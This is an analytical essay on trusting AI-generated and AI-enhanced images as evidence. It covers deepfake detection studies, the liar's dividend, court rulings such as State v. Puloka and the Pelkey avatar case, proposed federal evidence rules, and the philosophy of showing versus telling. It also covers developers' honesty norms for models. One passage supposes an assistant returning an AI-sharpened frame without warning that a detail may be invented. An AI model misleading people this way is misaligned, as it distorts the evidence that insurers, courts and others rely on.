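Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *The AI-mediated communication dilemma*, consider what social media users should do when AI may have helped produce what they see. Users who keep their normal level of trust will sometimes be gullible, but if they lower it across the board, they will sometimes disbelieve people who deserve to be believed, which is an injustice to them. Users often cannot tell which case they are in.

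The injustice can be serious. Rini notes that members of marginalised groups have used recordings to confront a disbelieving public, as with smartphone videos of police brutality against Black people in the United States. General distrust of video would hurt these groups most, because others are already less willing to take their word.

Viewers face a dilemma only if they cannot recognise fakes by looking, and the evidence suggests that they often cannot. The review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* cites a study by Köbis and colleagues in which people did no better than chance at telling deepfake videos from real ones, and overestimated their ability to do so. Expertise does not seem to solve the problem. Matthews based Derek's case on an experiment in which, as he reports it, radiologists failed to identify fake tumours 90 per cent of the time. Even after the researchers told them about the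 fakes, they misdiagnosed 60 per cent of the scans that contained one.

These tests used videos and medical scans, so the figures may not carry over to generated photographs. The fakes were also older. *The Authenticity Challenge* (de Vreese and Mattis, 2026) describes synthetic images, sound and video as increasingly hard to distinguish from human-made material, which gives no reason to expect viewers to do better now. Detection software may help, but Fallis told Northeastern Global News that tools for making fakes and tools for detecting them are in an "arms race".

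A viewer who is fairly good at spotting fakes can still reject many genuine pictures. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* presents a model in which the result depends on how common fakes are, how often a viewer spots them, and how often she accepts genuine videos. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose she sees 100 pictures, 10 of them fake, and compare two levels of suspicion.

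| | Moderately suspicious viewer | Very suspicious viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes she rejects | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Genuine pictures she rejects | 18 of 90 | 45 of 90 |
| Share of fakes among the pictures she accepts | 4% | 2% |

The moderately suspicious viewer already rejects more genuine pictures than fakes. If she becomes very suspicious, she rejects two more fakes but also 27 more genuine pictures. A bank checking identity documents might reasonably accept that trade, but someone following the news would miss a great deal of what happened. Harris makes a similar point that knowledge requires belief, so a person can't gain knowledge if she avoids error by believing nothing.

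### Politicians who dismiss real recordings

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what people gain by calling genuine evidence fake. Experiments have tested whether politicians benefit from doing this.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians, from a text or a video, and then read responses that the researchers attributed to those politicians. In some of these, the politician claimed the story was misinformation, either by stressing how hard it is to know what is true or by blaming political opponents. When the scandal was presented as text, both kinds of claim raised support for the politician more than silence or an apology did.

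The false claims mostly failed against video, although blaming opponents worked in one experiment. They also did not reduce general trust in the media. But the surveys ran from 2020 to 2022, before today's image and video generators, according to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*.

A newer experiment, reported in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), found a liar’s dividend for video too. In early 2024, a German sample of 182 people, most of them students, watched genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring their words. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a made-up statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. The table gives average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

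| | After a deepfake claim | After an apology |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, politician A | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership ability, politician B | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Video seems manipulated, politician A | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Video seems manipulated, politician B | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The false claim clearly worked better than the apology. It made people more inclined to think the video was manipulated, but it did not affect their trust in the media. Even after the subject of the genuine video had apologised for it, people were on average unsure about the video, rating it 4.09 on a scale where 4 meant "undecided".

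However, only about a sixth of the gain in leadership ratings came from participants believing that the video was manipulated. Much of the rest may have arisen because an apology admits the fault and so lowers ratings. Every group in the experiment read a response, so the results cannot show that lying worked better than silence. The video experiments by Schiff and colleagues included a group that read no response but none that read an apology, so the two sets of results do not directly conflict. Grohmann and colleagues also point out that participants were somewhat familiar with half of the earlier videos, which may have made those videos harder to dismiss.

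A sensible viewer should give such denials some weight, but usually not much. Take the viewer who was 84 per cent sure that the minister had met the arms dealer. Suppose the minister would call the picture a fake 95 times in 100 if they had not met, and 60 times in 100 if they had. When he denies it, her estimate should fall only to about 77 per cent. If guilty ministers denied such pictures as often as innocent ones, a denial should not change her estimate.

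### News photographs, unsourced images and known AI images

A reader may still believe by default what a photograph in an established newspaper plainly shows. Her knowledge that fakes are common would undercut a picture of unknown origin, but the newspaper's practice of checking pictures gives her a reason to think this one is genuine. If those checks reduce the chance of a fake of the minister's meeting to 1 in 1,000, the evidential ratio is about 83, not far below the original 100.

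This permission covers what she can see, such as two men at a table in a lobby. She relies on the newspaper's word for their names and the date, which are in the caption. Credible outlets can publish a fake by accident, so she should stop believing the picture if the newspaper withdraws it or other footage contradicts it. If the claim is very surprising or much depends on it, she should wait for a second source. She need not give up the belief just because the minister calls the picture a deepfake without offering evidence.

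Viewers do not have the same default permission to believe an unsourced realistic image. If an anonymous account posts the picture of the minister, a viewer who knows how easy such pictures are to make should not believe on that basis alone that the meeting took place. But she has no default permission to believe the picture is fake either, and if an honest witness took it, announcing that it is fake would wrong that witness. She can treat the picture as a reason to look for the earliest copy, the person who took it, or a view from another angle. Until she finds more evidence, she should change her estimate only as much as the picture's evidential ratio allows, and she may still think an unlikely claim is false.

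If a viewer knows from a label or from the presenter that an image is AI-generated, she should not believe anything about a particular event just because the image shows it. She may still rely on the presenter for details he vouches for, if he was in a position to know them. If the image is a reconstruction, she may also rely on any features that she has reason to think the original recording determined. She also should not conclude that whatever the image shows is false. The nephew's picture, for example, is not evidence that the cyclist's lamp was off.

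## How courts treat photographs and AI-made evidence

If the driver and the cyclist cannot settle, a judge may have to decide which of the insurer's five depictions a jury can see. American courts admit photographs mainly in two ways, either as part of a witness's testimony or as independent evidence.

### Pictorial testimony and the silent witness

Under the pictorial testimony theory, a witness looks at the photograph and swears that it fairly and accurately shows what she saw. She doesn't need to have taken it or to know anything about cameras. The photograph illustrates her testimony as a map or diagram might. John Henry Wigmore, who wrote a leading American treatise on evidence, held that a photograph has no value as evidence until a witness adopts it as her own testimony. A court could admit the sketch from the bus stop in the same way.

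The silent witness theory treats a photograph as evidence in its own right if someone proves that the process behind it is reliable. Courts needed this theory for X-rays and automatic cameras, which can record things no witness saw. In *United States v. Taylor* (1976), robbers had locked a bank's staff in the vault before the camera started, so no employee could testify that the film matched what she had seen. The appeals court instead accepted testimony from other witnesses about how the film was loaded, removed and developed. Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) now lets a party authenticate such evidence by describing the process and showing that it produces an accurate result.

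The pictorial testimony theory treats photographs as testimony, which is how Cavedon-Taylor treats handmade pictures. The silent witness theory is closer to his view that photographs give perceptual knowledge. The evidence in *Taylor* about how the film was loaded and developed concerns conditions like those Hopkins sets for a camera to work properly.

Neither match is exact. The passer-by could swear that her photograph fairly shows the restaurant and the street, and a judge could admit it on her word. The jurors would then look at the handlebars and form a view about a lamp she never noticed. In theory the photograph only illustrates her testimony, but she has no testimony to give about the lamp. The theory also allows pictures that no camera took. If the woman at the bus stop swore that the nephew's generated image fairly showed what she saw, a judge might let her use it as an illustration,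 and the lamp in it would carry exactly as much weight as her word.

The silent witness theory doesn't require anyone to see anything through the exhibit. For example, a court can admit the number printed by a breath tester on proof that the device is accurate. The theory is therefore closer to the view of AI systems as instruments than to Walton's view of photographs. People must still testify about the process, but as Magnus would point out, the bank's witnesses vouched for the film's history, not for who the robbers were.

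*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this rule conflates authenticity with reliability. An AI depiction can be authentic but unreliable. The shopkeeper can prove that the sharpened frame is exactly what his software produced, but the frame may still show the lamp inaccurately.

### Hearsay and machine statements

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies, largely because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. The federal rules define a statement as a *person's* assertion, so a machine's output is usually not hearsay.

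In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man charged with re-entering the United States illegally said that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. Prosecutors produced a Google Earth image with a pin at the coordinates that an agent had recorded. The appeals court held that the pin was not hearsay, because the program had placed and labelled it automatically. If someone had placed the pin by hand and typed a label, the label would have been that person's assertion, so one picture can contain both a machine's reading and a person's testimony.

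This agrees with the philosophers who deny that machines testify, but it leaves an awkward gap. Software can't be cross-examined, yet the hearsay rule, which protects parties from untested speakers, doesn't apply to it. Andrea Roth argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that machines can mislead in ways similar to human speakers, and she proposed safeguards designed for machines, such as access to the machine before trial.

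English criminal law classifies evidence differently, by whether a person made the representation. Section 115 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 defines a statement as a representation that a person makes by any means, and it expressly includes sketches and photofits. Section 129 covers representations that a person did not make but whose accuracy depends on information a person supplied, directly or indirectly. These are admissible as evidence of a fact only if someone proves that the information was accurate. Section 129 does not affect the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set.

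If prosecutors in England charged the driver and offered the AI summary to prove that the lamp was on, they would have to prove that what the waiter told the police was accurate, most obviously by calling him as a witness. An American court would probably reach a similar result by treating his words as hearsay, whatever software had passed them on. For the nephew's picture, section 129 would require proof that what he typed about the van's turn was accurate. Its requirements for the lamp are less clear, because he supplied nothing about it. The word "indirectly" could perhaps cover the people who captioned the training pictures, though it would be odd to ask whether their captions were accurate about this junction. The simpler objection is relevance, because American law treats evidence as relevant only if it makes a fact more or less probable, and a picture with an evidential ratio of 1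 leaves the probability unchanged.

### *State v. Puloka*

In 2021, a shooting outside a bar near Seattle killed three people. Prosecutors charged Joshua Puloka with murder, and he claimed self-defence. A bystander had filmed part of the incident on a phone, and Puloka's lawyers wanted to show the jury a version that AI software had enlarged and sharpened. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), Judge Leroy McCullough of King County Superior Court in Washington refused to admit that version.

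The defence's expert had experience making films but no forensic training, and he did not know what footage the developers had used to train the software. The prosecution's expert, a forensic video analyst, testified that the software had removed information from the clip and added detail that the phone never recorded. The enhanced version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original.

Washington's courts admit evidence from a new scientific method only if relevant experts generally accept the method. McCullough found that forensic video analysts had not accepted AI video enhancement. He also thought the enhanced video could confuse the jury, muddle eyewitness testimony and lead to a trial within the trial about a process that outsiders could not review. He wrote that the software used opaque methods to show what the model "thinks" should be there.

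The ruling came from a trial judge, so it binds no other court, and it does not rule out AI enhancement in general. Some features of the enhanced clip, such as where people stood, may well have depended on the scene, but the defence had no tests to show which ones. The ruling did not exclude the original clip, so the jury lost no recorded information, though the enhanced version may have been easier to follow.

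### The video of Christopher Pelkey

The enhanced clip began with a recording of the event, but an AI video shown to a judge at an Arizona sentencing in May 2025 depicted a speech that was never given. A jury had convicted Gabriel Horcasitas of manslaughter for shooting Christopher Pelkey in a road rage confrontation in 2021. *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) reports that nearly 50 people wrote to the court on Pelkey's behalf and ten spoke. His sister, Stacey Wales, also played the video, in which an AI likeness of Pelkey addressed the judge.

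The figure said it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI", expressed forgiveness for Horcasitas, and said that in another life he and Pelkey could have been friends. Wales wrote the words, as she told Gault (2026) in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, and she meant them to sway the judge. They were not what she would have said for herself, and she explains in ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* that she tried not to make her brother say what she was feeling.

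Judge Todd Lang told the court, "I loved that AI", and called the forgiveness genuine. He imposed the maximum sentence of ten and a half years. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld Horcasitas's conviction but threw out his sentence. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) sets out the arguments. Horcasitas said that the lifelike figure gave the words an authority they did not deserve. The state answered that the video reflected what Wales believed her brother, Pelkey, would have said, that the two had been close, and that the video fitted a statement Pelkey had once written. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state and the family also argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales.

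The judges held that the genuine footage in the video was permissible but the synthetic speech was unreliable. They compared the video with an earlier murder case in which a sentencing judge saw photographs of a police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs had come close to the limit of what was allowed, but they showed something that had happened. The judges wrote that the AI video "erases the interpretive distance" between the family's belief about Pelkey and his own voice. Because the figure was presented as a true representation of him, they wrote, "No disclaimer could cure that error."

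In the terms of the debate about testimony, Wales testified about what her brother would have said, and the video presented this as his saying it. Ted Mark's account of indirect reports had the same problem with what a speaker "would say". Wales told Gault she is ready to read the script aloud herself at the new hearing. The judge would then hear the same words as a grieving sister's opinion and could discount them accordingly.

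The judge may not have been confused. PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) quotes him telling the family that they had let Pelkey speak from his heart "as you saw it". He knew the words came from the family, yet he still treated the forgiveness as evidence of Pelkey's character. The court's account of the harm is less convincing. The avatar offered forgiveness, yet the sentence was harsher than prosecutors wanted, and the court conceded that the record did not show precisely how the video affected it. Perhaps the vivid depiction of the victim made the killing seem worse, as Horcasitas suggested, but nobody showed that it did.

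### The proposed federal rules

Two proposals would change the federal rules for such evidence. One, Rule 707, covers output that a party openly presents as a machine's work. Under the existing Rule 702, an expert's opinion must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods and apply those methods reliably to the case. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* explains that Rule 707 would impose the same four requirements on machine output offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have covered an expert who said the same thing. Simple instruments such as thermometers would be exempt. Without the new rule, a party might avoid these requirements by submitting an AI diagnosis, for example, without calling a doctor to defend it.

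Draft Rule 901(c) concerns items that one side calls fakes. At present, the party offering a photograph needs only enough evidence for a jury to be able to find it genuine. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, describes the draft's two steps:

1. The challenger must produce evidence from which a jury could find that generative AI fabricated the item, wholly or in part. Merely calling it fake is not enough.
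2. The party offering the item must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not genuine.

Suppose a judge thinks the passer-by's photograph has a 40 per cent chance of being genuine, but that a reasonable jury could believe her. The judge would admit the photograph under the present rule but exclude it under the draft if the driver's lawyer had passed the first step. According to the draft's explanatory note, testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily meet the higher standard, because a good fake could fool someone who was there. This would weaken the pictorial testimony route for disputed files and make their history matter more.

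Neither proposal is law. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts the rules, published Rule 707 for comment in August 2025, over the Justice Department's dissent, and received more than 70 written comments. In its May 2026 *Report to the Standing Committee*, it recommended no action for now and planned to study a revised version together with deepfakes. The committee decided in 2025 to keep Rule 901(c) in reserve instead of publishing it, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. When the committee discussed deepfakes again on 15 October 2026, the text was still an unapproved working draft. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

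### Whether courts need new rules

Much of the opposition to Rule 707 concerns its scope. WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation in Washington, objected that "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, includes any computer printout. Proskauer reports that a trial lawyers' association worried about the rule's effect on routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, and that other critics expected expert fees to favour rich litigants. The Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence. In the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), a witness objected to making judges translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms. This objection has some merit, because a machine cannot explain, as an expert can, how it applied a method to the facts. But the committee could answer it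 by writing standards for machines, such as error rates on similar material, and the objection does not address the gap that Rule 707 was meant to close.

The disagreement over deepfakes is partly about how often they appear in court. Brinsa reports that only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey in early 2026 said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. That is weak evidence of urgency, but the survey counted only challenges, so it missed any fake that nobody questioned. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026), Henry Zhuhao Wang and two colleagues argue that the existing rules assume that people can tell genuine media from synthetic. At the Boston meeting, a policy lawyer from OpenAI said she did not expect any scientific method to detect AI images in the future.

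In *Deepest Fakes*, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) accept that perfect fakes are coming but still think courts can manage. They argue that judges and juries have always dealt with lying witnesses and doctored photographs, and that the legal process protects courts by having each side probe the other's evidence and its context.

A recent Iowa case, *State v. Amyda*, offers some support to both camps. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) reports that a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. Police never found the device that recorded it, but she recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. The Iowa Supreme Court held that this was enough to authenticate the video. The defendant's lawyer had pointed to famous deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had altered this video.

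The existing rule handled that case well, and draft Rule 901(c) would have changed nothing because the challenge would have failed at the first step. But Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, has proposed a list of facts that could satisfy that step, including missing metadata and the absence of the original file. A future defendant who destroyed his phone might point to those gaps, and the prosecution would then carry the heavier burden partly because of what he did. A court applying the draft would need to ask who was responsible for a missing file before treating it as a sign of fakery.

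Canadian judges already have guidance that applies existing principles both to fakes and to false claims that evidence is fake, according to Lee (2026) in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*. One Ontario court rejected unsupported allegations that police had manipulated body-camera footage. Ontario is also drafting civil rules on AI evidence and deepfakes, according to Wilbur (2026) in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*.

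### Viewers without cross-examination

Some court practices work just as well in everyday life. Like the Iowa court, a viewer can require a specific reason before she accepts that a recording is fake. She can also ask for the original when someone shows her an enhanced version, and ask who wrote the words when a dead man appears to speak.

A court's confidence in an exhibit depends largely on safeguards that someone scrolling through a feed doesn't have. Opposing parties look for flaws in the exhibit, a judge can order people to hand over files and answer questions, and a witness who lies risks prosecution. The judge can also keep a misleading picture from the jury, while the person scrolling has seen the picture before she can ask anything about it.

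Courts do worse when nobody contests the evidence. Horcasitas did not object to the Pelkey video at the sentencing. In a federal case in Texas that Brinsa describes, an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, possibly made without AI, which helped produce an indictment. Federal indictments come from grand juries, which do not hear from defence lawyers. Like those grand jurors, a viewer alone with a video hears nobody challenge it, although she does not have to reach a decision.

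## Honesty norms for output that looks like a record

Outside a courtroom, viewers have no lawyer to question a depiction for them, so they depend a good deal on the honesty of whoever presents it. Even if the depiction gets the scene right, the presenter can mislead viewers by letting them believe something false about how it was made, and therefore about how much they need to trust the presenter.

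### Herod, a photograph and a drawing

In *Meaning*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1957) compared two ways a man might try to make Mr X believe that Mr Y has been too familiar with Mrs X. The man can show Mr X a photograph of the pair or a drawing he has made of the same scene. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he had come across it by accident. The drawing will do so only if Mr X thinks the man meant to inform him and wasn't just doodling.

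Grice's other example is Herod, who presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist. Herod wants her to believe that John is dead, and he wants her to realise that he wants this. But she doesn't have to take his word for it, because she can see the head. Grice concluded that a speaker tells a listener something only if he intends her to believe it partly because she recognises that he wants her to. Herod doesn't intend this, so he openly lets Salome know that John is dead without telling her.

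Philosophers now usually call this showing. Megan Hyska, in *The politics of past and future* (2025), defines it a little more strictly. A person who shows something intends to convince her audience through independent evidence, meaning evidence that would keep its force even if they stopped trusting her. She must also act openly. Someone who gets up for a glass of water and happens to uncover a view of a tree has not shown anyone the tree.

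The cyclist shows the insurer the light if he hands her the passer-by's photograph and points to the handlebars, whereas the woman at the bus stop tells the insurer about it by handing over the sketch.

Hyska points out that the distinction between showing and telling is separate from the one between perception and testimony. It concerns whether the evidence depends on the speaker's intentions, whatever kind it is. A man who holds out his watch shows a stranger the time, although the stranger has to infer it from the hands. A person can probably even show testimony, by pointing to somebody else who is speaking. Similarly, someone who gives the insurer a recording of the waiter's interview shows her what the waiter said, even though she has to take the waiter's word about the lamp, whereas someone who gives her the AI summary tells her what the waiter said. People can therefore mistake a summary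 for a showing as easily as they can a generated picture.

### What speakers lose when fakes are easy

Rini, Fallis and Matthews asked how fakes affect viewers, while Hyska asks how they affect people who use pictures to communicate. Photography had greatly expanded what those people could show. The painter Ernest Meissonier, who had studied horses for thirty years, learned from Eadweard Muybridge's 1870s photographs of the stages of a gallop that he had been painting horses wrongly. Photographs could even keep their force when people used them for opposite aims. White mobs in the United States celebrated lynchings by circulating pictures of them as postcards, and the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, later used the same pictures to expose the mobs' depravity.

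On Hyska's account, people can use a medium to show things, rather than only tell them, only if they believe that others cannot or will not fabricate it at will. Image generators threaten that belief. Suppose the cyclist has a genuine photograph, but the insurer knows he could easily have generated one. If she doesn't trust him, he cannot expect her to accept that it is a photograph. If she does trust him, she accepts it as a photograph because she thinks he is honest, so its force depends on her opinion of him. Hyska concludes that he can only tell her things with it.

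That seems too strong where the insurer trusts the cyclist. As Magnus's distinction suggests, he tells her that the picture is genuine, and the picture then shows her the handlebars. If she thinks he is honest but a poor observer, a sketch by him would be weak evidence, but his photograph would be as good as ever. Hyska is right, though, that the photograph loses its force as evidence once she doubts his honesty. Herod did not need to be trusted in this way.

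Habgood-Coote's appeal to professional norms also applies here. Hyska answers that a norm against faking works only as far as people can catch the fakers. She allows that new arrangements might restore what photographs have lost, for instance by tying each image to a record of its origin that no single person can alter.

Hyska minds about the loss for a moral reason. She imagines a man and a woman campaigning together against a corrupt local politician. The woman has seen incriminating emails and a secretly filmed video. The man, a small business owner, joins on her word alone, although the politician could refuse him a liquor licence. He risks his livelihood on her word, while nothing she does depends on his. Philosophers such as Philip Pettit hold that an imbalance of power like this can be objectionable even if the stronger party never abuses it. If the woman had shown him the video, he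 would still have needed her to bring it to him, but he could keep believing it without continuing to trust her. Hyska adds that because showing is open, it lets him see that the woman wants to deal with him as an equal, and so expresses respect. Hyska does not claim that telling is wrong, or that anyone has a duty to show.

Showing removes less of the imbalance than this suggests, because the woman still chooses which emails he sees. But the argument explains why passing off telling as showing is a separate wrong. If she had generated the video, he would believe he no longer depended on her when he depended on her completely.

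Synthetic media also make some kinds of telling easier, because people who cannot draw can now show others their dreams, hopes and fears as pictures. In 2023, the American commentator Jack Posobiec broadcast a deepfake of President Joe Biden invoking conscription, then appeared on screen and called it an AI "pre-creation" of what could happen. Because no camera can record the future, Hyska sees a shift in what people can communicate, from a shared past towards imagined futures, though she doesn't know whether the shift is for the better.

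### Four norms and some hard cases

Four norms seem to follow for anyone who presents an AI depiction.

1. Do not present telling as showing.
2. Say which features come from a recording and which a model inferred.
3. Name a person or organisation that answers for the content.
4. Do not give something the look of a record if there is no record behind it.

Hyska's argument supports the first rule. The rule about inferred features is needed because one image can combine details with very different evidential ratios, as the sharpened security-camera frame does. The rule about naming someone follows from the fact that the presenter, unlike the software, can testify through a picture. The last rule is needed because an explanation can be separated from the footage it explains. If someone cut Posobiec's broadcast just before he appeared, the clip would show a president announcing conscription without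 Posobiec's explanation.

The rule about looks should cover only depictions that somebody could reasonably take for a record. Taken literally, it would also forbid harmless jokes, such as a photorealistic picture of a mayor riding a giant lobster down the high street, posted on the day she cancels the ferry. That picture looks like a photograph and has no record behind it, but its content gives the joke away even to people who know nothing about whoever posted it, and it is funnier for looking real. A picture of the same mayor asleep in a council meeting would need a label, because that could plausibly have happened.

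The demand to separate recorded features from inferred ones is hard to apply to a restored family photograph. Suppose a water stain had destroyed half of a great-grandmother's mouth, and software filled it in, removed the dust and sharpened her eyes. The family probably wouldn't want every altered pixel listed beside the photograph, but a cousin who says her daughter has the great-grandmother's smile is relying on the part that the software invented. A reasonable version of the norm requires the presenter to keep the original and mention the inferred features that people are likely to rely on, for which a note on the back of the frame is enough.

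The same version is stricter for the shopkeeper. The insurer wants his sharpened frame only to learn about the lamp, so he has to tell her that the software may have added the lamp. If he doesn't know which details the software added, he has to say so.

The demand for a name is harder to meet in a documentary re-enactment. The credits may list two hundred people without showing who is accountable for the lit lamp on the actor's bicycle. The director may have taken that detail from a researcher, who took it from a summary of the waiter's interview. A name is useful only if the person named knows which details rest on evidence and is willing to answer questions about them.

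Viewers generally understand that actors in a re-enactment are telling them a story. That understanding fails if the director imitates the grain and angle of the real footage and cuts between it and his own scenes. A caption on the invented scenes would help, and so would a visibly different style. An actor who looks unlike the real person also reminds viewers that they are not watching the event. A generated likeness removes that reminder, so generated re-enactments need a caption or a different style more than acted ones do.

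### A true picture that nobody took

Suppose the lamp really was on, and the nephew's generated image happens to match the scene in every detail anyone will ask about. He sends it to the insurer with the words "The junction, just before midnight", and she takes it for a photograph.

On the usual definition, he hasn't lied, because lying requires asserting something you believe to be false. If he had written that a friend took the picture, he would have lied about the picture but not about the collision. He has still misled the insurer, because he led her to believe something false that he never stated. People often think misleading is less bad than lying, partly because the audience draws the false conclusion for itself, but that excuse is weak here because a photorealistic image invites the conclusion and the insurer could not have avoided it by looking harder.

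Truth is also a low standard for what one vouches for. Timothy Williamson has argued that one should assert only what one knows. In the usual example, someone tells a friend that her lottery ticket has lost, going only by the odds. It seems wrong to say this even if the ticket did lose. The nephew is in the same position if he vouches for the lamp because most cyclists use lights at night, since the picture is true only by luck.

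The knowledge norm doesn't rule out every dishonest picture. Suppose the cyclist makes the image himself. He knows the lamp was on because he remembers switching it on, and he has checked every other detail that matters. If he explains that a machine drew the picture from his account, he has given honest testimony in the form of a vivid sketch. But if he lets the insurer take it for a photograph, he is dishonest even though he vouches only for things he knows, because he deceives her about what kind of evidence she has.

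Suppose, using invented figures, that a cyclist in his position would say the lamp was on in 95 of 100 cases where it was on, and in 50 of 100 where it was off. His word then has an evidential ratio of 1.9, which should raise an insurer's confidence that the lamp was on from 20 per cent to about 32 per cent. If she mistakes his picture for a photograph with a ratio of 45, like the passer-by's, her confidence will rise to 92 per cent. Her belief is true, but she holds it far more firmly than her evidence allows, and she may see no point in asking the restaurant for its own footage. The driver also loses out, because he could have questioned the cyclist's word but sees no use in disputing what he takes to be a photograph.

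### What developers ask of their models

Developers' published honesty rules mostly concern what a model says in its own voice. (They can train it to follow such rules whether or not its sentences count as assertions in the philosophers' sense.)

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 version) says that its model Claude should assert only what it believes to be true and convey no more confidence than it has. Claude should also avoid creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. These norms apply only to sincere assertions, which are first-person claims that something is true. They don't apply to performative assertions, which both parties know are not direct expressions of Claude's own views, as when a user asks for a persuasive essay.

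AI-generated text can reach readers who don't know the context in which it was requested. Suppose an employee at an insurance company asks a model for a mock police report to train new staff. The request makes clear that the report is fiction, but a colleague who later finds it in the file does not know that.

Summaries seem to fall partly under the honesty norms and partly outside them. If the insurer asks Claude what the waiter said, the reply is presumably a sincere assertion, and dropping his "I think" would convey too much confidence. If she asks for a page to put on file, the constitution's section on avoiding harm also matters. There, Anthropic writes that it does not want Claude to produce deceptive artifacts, and it gives essays, code and summaries as examples of artifacts. It doesn't list pictures, though the wording leaves room for them. This protection is weaker than the honesty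 norms, because Anthropic wants honesty to be almost an absolute rule, whereas avoiding harm involves weighing harms against benefits.

Anthropic holds output that nobody explicitly requested to a higher standard than output that a user asked for. That would be a sensible way to treat a lamp that a model adds to a depiction unasked.

In the October version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) extended its rule against lying to more people but made it easier to set aside. By default, the assistant should not mislead users, developers or third parties, either by making untrue statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. The part about withholding could well apply to pictures. An assistant that knowingly returns a sharpened frame without warning that the lamp may be a guess has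 arguably broken the rule. But the warning would go to the shopkeeper, and the rule doesn't require him to pass it on to the insurer.

A user or developer could also override this default by explicit instruction. OpenAI noted that people who use a model's output to mislead others may violate its usage policies, which puts much of the responsibility on them. In one of its examples, the assistant may make up government statistics for a user's satirical article because the user has no "reasonable expectation of truth". The article's readers matter more, as with the picture of the sleeping mayor, because they did not see the user ask for something false.

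OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a revised version of the document built around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. By that description, the value still concerns the model's candour, not how its pictures will look to strangers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

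### Newsrooms and journals

News agencies and scientific journals regulate the finished item, regardless of who or what made it. In its 2023 standards for generative AI, the Associated Press forbids its journalists to use such tools to add anything to a photograph, video or sound recording, or remove anything from it. The agency may distribute a generated image if the image is the subject of a story and the caption clearly labels it. For text, the agency tells journalists to treat a model's output as unvetted source material.

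The agency's standards cover both summaries and pictures but treat them differently, for good reason. An editor can compare a summary with the transcript and restore the waiter's "I think", but she cannot turn a generated lamp into a recorded one by editing, even if she finds out that the real lamp was on.

The ban on altering photographs is stricter than the norm about recorded and inferred features, because it rules out even additions that the agency would have disclosed. That makes sense for an organisation whose pictures appear in thousands of outlets with captions that others may shorten. But the ban is hard to apply to a phone that adds detail automatically. If the passer-by sold her photograph to the agency, she and its editors might not know whether software had tidied up the light at the handlebars.

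*Nature* is stricter about AI-generated images than about AI-generated text. Since 2023, the journal has refused most images made with generative AI, with exceptions such as articles about AI itself. Authors who use other machine-learning tools to enhance an image must disclose it in the caption. Authors may use language models for text, including summaries, as long as they document any substantial use. They may not list a model as an author, because an author has to be accountable for the work.

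### An arrest photograph and a clinical image

In January 2026, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest at a church in St Paul, Minnesota. Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong's face was composed. The White House later posted an altered version that showed her in tears. After journalists pointed out the alteration, a White House official wrote online that "the memes will continue".

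The picture fails the test that the lobster passes, although the official's reply treats it as a joke. People often cry when they are arrested, so nothing in the content reveals the alteration. Nearly everything else in the picture came from a camera, which makes it more deceptive than a wholly invented scene, because a viewer who checked the clothes or the background against other footage would have found only reasons to believe the rest. The alteration was a claim that the arrest had broken her composure, but it looked like part of the camera's record.

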